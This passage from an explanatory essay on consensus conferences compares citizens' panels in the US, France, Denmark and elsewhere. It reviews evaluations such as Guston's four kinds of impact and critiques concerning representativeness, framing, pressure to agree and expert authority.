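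That is stronger evidence of learning than the recollections of satisfied participants, and it suggests that the benefit extended beyond a handful of panellists. But people who give up their time to hear about human genetics are probably more willing to learn than most, so the result doesn't show what the same event would do for an average citizen. Guston considered the Dutch approach quantitatively more refined than his own, but noted that it addressed only the effect on lay people. It did not show whether ministers or members of parliament learned anything, even though this conference had better access to them than the British one.

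### The United States, 1997: telecommunications

Richard Sclove brought the method to the United States through the Loka Institute, a non-profit he directed that campaigned for public participation in decisions about science. His partners included a citizenship programme at Tufts University near Boston, the Massachusetts Foundation for the Humanities, *Technology Review* magazine and the federal National Science Foundation. The "Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy" met at Tufts from 2 to 4 April 1997. It cost about $64,000, which the organisers kept down by recruiting only from the Boston area.

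No public body had asked for the panel's advice. The organisers chose telecommunications because they thought the media would be most interested in it, and because regulators were still working out how to apply the Telecommunications Act of 1996. They tried and failed to involve Vice President Al Gore and the head of the federal telecommunications agency. Their federal connections were instead a congressman's aide and an official who handled the agency's relations with Congress.

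Recruitment was more active than in Denmark. Student volunteers called about 1,000 randomly chosen telephone numbers and found 125 candidates, nine of whom joined the panel. Staff recruited six more through posters and community organisations to get a better mix of race, age, education and computer use. Six of the fifteen panellists had no experience of computers. Each panellist received $100 a day. The organisers acknowledged that their choices probably favoured civic-minded people. The recruitment pack also included an article by Sclove on the promise of consensus conferences.

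The panel heard sixteen experts, seven of them from companies. Six of the sixteen, including Sclove, also sat on the twelve-member steering committee that oversaw the exercise. The biggest departure from the Danish procedure was that the lay panel did not question all the experts together on the second day, because the organisers could not afford to pay them to stay. The panel still produced a four-page statement that called for privacy protection on the internet, community involvement in telecommunications policy, and a share of high-tech companies' earnings for communities and non-profit groups.

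### Guston's four kinds of impact

The organisers had meant to commission an evaluation but ran out of money, so Guston volunteered his graduate class at Rutgers University. Seven to nine months after the panel met, his students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the 15 panellists and all but two of the experts. Guston wanted to find out what a future sponsor could expect to get for its effort.

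Evaluators of policy studies usually look for actual impact and impact on general thinking. Guston thought this would miss much of what a citizens' panel is for, because a panel can teach people something without changing any policy. He added two kinds of impact, learning by experts and organisers and learning by lay people. Either group could learn about the subject, the process of citizen participation, or themselves.

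| Kind of impact | Where Guston looked | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Actual impact | Laws, budgets, regulations and other public decisions | None |
| Impact on general thinking | Policymakers' agendas, vocabulary and framing | Little or nothing on telecommunications; some interest in citizens' panels |
| Training of knowledgeable personnel | Learning by experts, organisers and steering committee members | 3 of 20 learned about telecommunications; 11 of 20 learned about citizen participation |
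| Interaction with lay knowledge | Learning by panellists and the wider public | 9 of 14 panellists learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications; little reached the public |

The firmest result is that no respondent, including those who worked in government, could name a decision that the panel had changed. Some blamed politicians for not caring what people think, but the panellists had also made their statement easy to ignore by choosing to write about things other than the upcoming legislation on which staff had briefed them. Government respondents found the topic too broad and the timing poor, since Congress had already passed the main law. None of the three congressional staff whom the students interviewed reported passing the statement beyond their own office.

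The panel did somewhat better at advertising the method. A steering committee member briefed three federal agencies, and students at McMaster University in Canada ran a small panel on compulsory laptops, citing the Boston panel. Guston's class also surveyed readers of two email lists, and six of the twelve who replied said the panel had influenced their thinking about citizens' role in technical issues. But nine of the twelve had heard of the panel through Loka's bulletin, and most of those it influenced said it had confirmed what they already believed. Eleven of the twenty experts and organisers learned about participation, but many had similarly been favourable from the start, having joined in the hope of learning that it works.

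The panellists' answers are more persuasive because several described something they had done. Four had gone online since the panel and two had enrolled in computer classes. All fourteen said they had kept following the subject, and ten had advised family, friends or neighbours about it. One organiser told the interviewers that it would be hard to take part and learn nothing. Still, the panellists' answers are self-reports made months later, and no test measured what they knew beforehand.

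The civic effects were smaller than the organisers believed. One steering committee member had "no doubt" that the panellists felt more empowered, but only four of the fourteen said they did. Two had joined new groups, and another two said they were already too active, which is unsurprising for a panel that leaned towards the civic-minded. Five were dissatisfied with the final statement, and one complained of having to rush it. Even so, all fourteen said they would be very likely to serve again. Twelve thought such panels could help rebuild trust in government, though some added that the government would have to act on the advice. Guston concluded that running more panels without trying harder to influence decisions would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

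### Whether the panel proved the sceptics wrong

Sclove wrote that the panel "decisively proves the sceptics wrong", meaning those who thought Americans were too apathetic, too badly educated and too different from one another for a Danish method to work. He pointed out that all fifteen panellists attended both preparatory weekends and the final forum, and that their questions were sometimes more technical than the experts' testimony.

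Guston's results support Sclove's narrow point that a mixed group of Americans could do the work and agree on a text. This group did both, though some members had never used a computer. The results are weaker evidence about apathy, because the organisers had recruited the fifteen participants with some effort and paid them to attend. Nor do the results refute doubts that politicians would listen.

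Sclove himself reported a serious flaw affecting the quality of the panel's judgement. The panel heard three enthusiasts for computers in schools and no critic, although he thought it should hear at least three very different opinions on any disputed issue. One steering committee member left the same sessions convinced that there was no evidence that computers improve learning, and was disappointed that the panel had "joined the rush to hardwire every school". The panellists may have valued computer skills for other reasons. Sclove thought the process had worked reasonably well without the joint cross-examination, but he regretted losing it because it lets a panel play the experts off against one another. It would have helped on school computers only if the organisers had also invited someone who disagreed.

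## What comparisons between countries show, and where advocates and critics differ

Marris and Joly counted at least nineteen consensus conferences held in twelve countries outside Denmark by the end of 1999, using a list on the website of Sclove's Loka Institute. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, used the same list in May 2004 and counted 50 or more conferences in sixteen countries. Horst and Irwin found eighteen countries on it in March 2009. The three counts are not independent, because they all rely on this list, and the organisation that published it promoted the method. They are also better evidence of how many countries tried a conference than of how many kept holding them, since six of the twelve countries had held only one by 1999.

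Ten of the nineteen conferences dealt with genetic modification in food and farming. Marris and Joly think public bodies turned to lay panels because their usual procedures had failed to settle a dispute, and doubt that so many governments had suddenly become keen on citizens' advice. Farmers first grew genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, so most of these panels met after companies and regulators had made the main decisions. The Board's original idea was to consult citizens before then.

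This explanation fits France well but Austria and Switzerland less well, because people there thought the subject too sensitive for a first attempt. Austria began with ozone pollution instead. The Swiss held a "Publiforum" on electricity in May 1998, a month before the French conference, according to *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*.

The 1999 list includes a Norwegian conference on genetically modified food in 1996 and two Japanese conferences, one on gene therapy in 1998 and one on the "high information society" in 1999. It gives only the year and topic of each, so it doesn't show how either country used the format.

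### How French institutions reshaped the method

In November 1997 France's new left-green government announced that farmers could grow a genetically modified maize and that it would hold a public debate on such crops, using the Danish model. Campaigners complained that the government was consulting people about something it had already decided.

Marris and Joly, who interviewed many of those involved, think the conference also gave the government more time. The European Commission was pressing France to ratify approvals for other crops, and the United States wanted to export them. The government promised to finish before July 1998, so the organisers had six months, about half the time the Board considers necessary, and the conference took place during the football World Cup.

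The government handed the job to parliament's technology assessment office, where a Socialist member, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, ran the conference alongside his own inquiry into the same subject. The organisers followed the Danish procedure closely, with three changes:

- They kept interest groups off the steering committee, which consisted of Le Déaut's four scientific advisers and three social scientists.
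- They held no hearing for interested parties.
- They had a marketing agency recruit the panel, because they feared that newspaper advertisements would attract people planted by pressure groups.

The changes were meant to keep partisans from taking over the debate, but they made environmental groups suspicious, and several refused to take part. Marris and Joly trace the changes to a French idea of the state as an impartial body entitled to settle an argument after hearing everyone. This view treats publicly employed professors, but not campaigners, as able to brief a panel neutrally. The organisers also dropped the Danish name and called the event a "citizens' conference", since everyone agreed that "consensus" would suggest manipulation.

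The panel surprised its hosts by interrupting experts and making them return to points it considered important. After questioning 27 experts, it spent twenty hours writing a report in which it accepted genetically modified crops on four conditions. These were reliable labelling, a role for representatives of society in regulation, a law making someone liable for harm discovered later, and an end to developers' use of antibiotic resistance genes as laboratory markers. Part of the panel favoured a moratorium until these conditions were met.

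Le Déaut's own report came eight days later and agreed with most of this. In July 1998 the government approved two more lines of maize and suspended crops such as oilseed rape for two years. It decided to judge antibiotic-resistance genes case by case, against the panel's wishes.

This was essentially the policy of November 1997, and the government never replied to the panel. Marris and Joly conclude that the conference strengthened a line that some people in government had disputed. Their interviews support this, although the senior civil servants who told them the panel had backed the government had an obvious reason to think so. Most members of their focus groups had not heard of the conference, so it did little to inform the wider public.

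### Studies that keep the topic the same

Several researchers have compared conferences on the same subject, so that differences in topic can't explain differences in results. *Democracy at its best?* (Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe, 2007) compares conferences on genetically modified organisms in France, Norway and Denmark. Earlier evaluators had mostly assumed that everyone agreed on what such a conference was for. Nielsen and colleagues found that people in the three countries had very different ideas about what participation meant, how much lay knowledge should count beside technical expertise, and what role a layperson should play. They linked these ideas to different views of what makes a decision democratically legitimate.

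If they are right, judging conferences in every country by the same criteria is misleading. A French official who wanted the public to understand biotechnology better could call a conference successful even if it changed no policy, while someone who expected citizens to shape the policy would call the same conference a failure.

Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They emphasised the political system more than ideas about participation, and argued that a lay panel's potential differs greatly between kinds of political system. A conference summary of the same research, with the same title, classes Denmark as "actively inclusive". The French case fits their argument, since the government there started the process but left open what it would do with the result.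 But with only three countries, it is hard to separate the effect of the political system from that of the organiser or the timing.

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares the best-matched cases, because Denmark, Canada and Australia all held conferences on food biotechnology in March 1999. The Australian panel had fourteen members, including a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader. Hendriks writes that the panel's report astonished politicians, officials and the panellists themselves.

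An advocacy group had started the Australian conference, and this kind of sponsorship was common. Hendriks's other examples include research institutions in Canada and an international development agency in South Korea. She found little evidence that conferences outside Denmark substantially affected policy, and thinks one reason is that most lacked the support of a body like the Board. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the French conference belonged to a parliamentary office and still changed policy little.

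### Whether the method depends on a Danish ideal

Horst and Irwin look for the explanation in Danish history, arguing that the consensus conference expresses an ideal of the common good associated with N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician. Grundtvig wanted ordinary people to educate themselves through conversation in folk high schools, and he thought farmers understood practical life better than scholars did. Danes call this outlook *folkelig*, which suggests something popular, unpretentious and national.

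From the late 1960s, left-wing critics of science drew on the same tradition and presented lay people as the only participants with no special interest to defend. A Danish panel therefore starts with a shared sense of who "we" are, while a panel elsewhere might have to build one during its discussions.

Without claiming that conferences outside Denmark are pointless, Horst and Irwin object to treating the conference as a self-contained tool that any government can add to its procedures with little thought about the setting. *Innovating public participation methods*, by Voß and Amelung, describes something like this happening in the 1990s, when organisers detached formats such as the consensus conference from the places that had produced them and spread them widely. Participation then became a field of expertise in its own right, although these methods had begun as a protest against rule by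 experts.

Denmark had both the cultural ideal and a public body with access to parliament, so the Danish record can't show which mattered more. This weakens the cultural argument. Horst and Irwin also worked from the history of ideas, not from observing panels, and they warn that Grundtvig stands for a much larger set of influences.

Nielsen and colleagues found that Norwegian ideas about participation differed from Danish ones. If Grundtvig's ideas matter most, the method ought to be easy to export to Norway, a close neighbour with folk high schools of its own. The finding supports the general claim that the method's meaning changes between countries, and suggests that a shared Grundtvigian background is not enough to preserve it.

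Organisers in Japan ran two conferences in consecutive years, although the country had no tradition comparable to Denmark's. This doesn't contradict Horst and Irwin, who don't think that only Danes can hold a consensus conference. A proper test of their argument would need evidence of how the Japanese panellists saw their role and whether officials listened to them.

France is more informative, because the procedure stayed almost the same while the organisers' purpose changed. The French panel worked much as Danish panels do. It took control of the questioning and set conditions instead of voting for or against the technology. Lay people therefore seem able to do the job in different countries, but the authorities' reasons for asking them, and their willingness to act on the answer, seem to depend much more on the country.

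### Small panels and the organisers' framing

French campaigners objected that fifteen people could not represent the whole population, and often proposed a referendum instead. Advocates reply that they aim only for a diverse panel, and Hendriks adds that people in a mixed group are less likely to reinforce one another's opinions.

This is a good reply as long as nobody uses the panel as an opinion poll. Le Déaut came close to doing so when he stressed that he had consulted "ordinary French people" as well as experts. The panel can offer reasons that a varied group of people found convincing after hearing the evidence, and readers can judge those reasons for themselves.

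Self-selection is harder to answer, because even people invited at random must agree to give up about eight days. Organisers can pay them or follow up with the reluctant, but Hendriks accepts that this only reduces the problem. The French organisers tried to solve it by using the marketing agency, but this created a new problem because campaigners did not know what criteria the agency had used.

Critics also say that organisers decide too much before the panel meets. In France, the steering committee gave the people who briefed the panel a list of themes from Le Déaut's private hearings, and the panel chose its experts from those he had already heard. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) describes a subtler Danish example from May 2003, when the Board held a conference on environmental economics as a policy tool. The briefing material assumed that environmental economics would become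 more influential. Blok does not think the Board biased the discussion, but he thinks this assumption made it seem unrealistic to reject the approach outright.

The usual reply is that panellists write their own questions and can resist the organisers, as they sometimes do. Marris and Joly mention that the British panel of 1994, amid public accusations of manipulation, sent the steering committee's representatives and its own facilitator out of the room while it wrote its report. The French panel asked for a liability law, although liability had been a minor issue in the French debate until then. But panels find it harder to notice a subject that nobody has raised than to resist the organisers. The French panel made no recommendation on patents, which became a public issue in France only that summer.

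### Pressure to agree

Under the Board's 1999 guidelines, which Marris and Joly quote, the panel should seek the widest possible agreement, with minority opinions allowed only where views differ very widely. Nobody forces the panel to be unanimous, but critics have a point, because a panellist with a moderate objection may have to choose between dropping it and insisting that the disagreement is serious. Horst and Irwin quote Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who asked in a 2007 report for the European Commission why consensus should be more useful to policymakers than knowing where people really disagree.

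Hendriks replies that the method allows dissent, and that panels outside Denmark record it in majority and minority statements. At a German conference on genetic diagnostics in 2001, all eleven women on the panel opposed testing embryos before implantation, and all but one of the men supported it. Hendriks writes that neither the expert committees nor the wider public debate had revealed this difference.

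One panel can't show that German men and women in general were divided in this way, but the split gave policymakers good reason to investigate. A report that played it down would have been less useful. The reply works well for organisers who record such disagreement, but less well for those who strictly follow the Board's written rule.

### Experts' authority in the room

Lay people who have just learned about a subject may defer to whoever seems to know most. Blok's study of the 2003 conference is useful here because the conference examined the experts' own discipline, environmental economics, which puts money values on environmental costs and benefits. The subject had become political in Denmark after the government elected in 2001 promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute that relied heavily on such calculations, headed by Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of environmentalists.

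Blok attended the conference in the audience, studied its documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator. Nine of the nineteen experts were economists by education. Despite their numbers and technical fluency, the panel gave the economists a reluctant "yes, but". It accepted the method as a practical tool on several conditions, including that analysts state their uncertainties publicly and work with other disciplines. It also wanted politicians, not economists, to take responsibility for ethical choices.

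Two other experts did most to weaken the economists' position. A natural scientist talked about dangers nobody has thought of yet, which are hard to include in a calculation. An environmental sociologist proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay, so a high rate makes distant damage count for little. The economists debated her proposal and revealed how much they disagreed about the right rate. The panel put that disagreement in its report and repeated some of her ethical points almost word for word.

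One economist argued that "a number is better than no number", and several blamed the uncertainties on gaps in natural science. The coordinator told Blok that panellists lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen, and some of the economists later said the same about the panel.

Blok concludes that the conference works partly as an "expert dissent conference", in which citizens learn most when experts challenge one another in public. This only partly answers the worry that citizens defer to experts. The critics whom the panel seems to have trusted could argue with the economists in technical terms, whereas Blok thought the speakers from the ethics council and a conservation group were easier to dismiss as vague. Experts still had great authority, but no single group had all of it. How well dissent guards against deference therefore depends on which experts the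 organisers choose, and Blok found it curious that they had invited no self-declared ecological economist, although Denmark had several.

He could not observe the panel's private discussions, so he inferred whom it trusted mainly from its report. Panellists may have repeated the sociologist's points because they already agreed with her. The conference had little immediate effect on politicians. Parliament's environmental policy group did not discuss the panel's statement, a lack of interest that the coordinator called unusual.

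### Klüver and Perko

The Springer volume *Fairness and Competence in Citizen Participation* pairs an advocate with a critic for each of eight formats (Renn, Webler and Schweizer, 2025, *Introduction*). Klüver, now at Democracy X, argues for the consensus conference. Tanja Perko of the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre wrote the critical chapter, *The Danish Consensus Conference*.

Advocates and critics agree on the basic procedure but disagree about what an assessment should focus on. Klüver focuses on the citizens' control of the process. He considers the method suitable for complex and controversial subjects, and writes that people still use it.

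Perko also examines the procedure, but she adds criteria that the procedure alone cannot meet, including whether institutions are committed to using the result, whether the timing is right, how the process handles competing claims to knowledge, and what resources it needs. Hendriks estimated in 2005 that one conference cost between $70,000 and $200,000, and suggested comparing this with the cost of an expert committee or a parliamentary inquiry.

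Klüver's account of citizens in control describes quite well how the French panel handled the experts. It is less accurate about the choice of experts, and it has little bearing on what the government did afterwards. Perko's questions about commitment and timing cover most of what went wrong.

*Conclusions and Outlook* (Schweizer, Renn and Webler, 2025), by the volume's editors, draws lessons from all eight formats and concludes that participation must connect to policymaking institutions to have influence. It also warns that random selection can miss the people most alienated from politics unless organisers make a special effort to reach them. *Book Analyses Methods for Fair Citizen Participation* (RIFS, 2026), a summary from the editors' institute, recommends separate focus groups for such people. These would supplement the consensus conference's panel of fifteen, which would otherwise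 have to speak for everyone.
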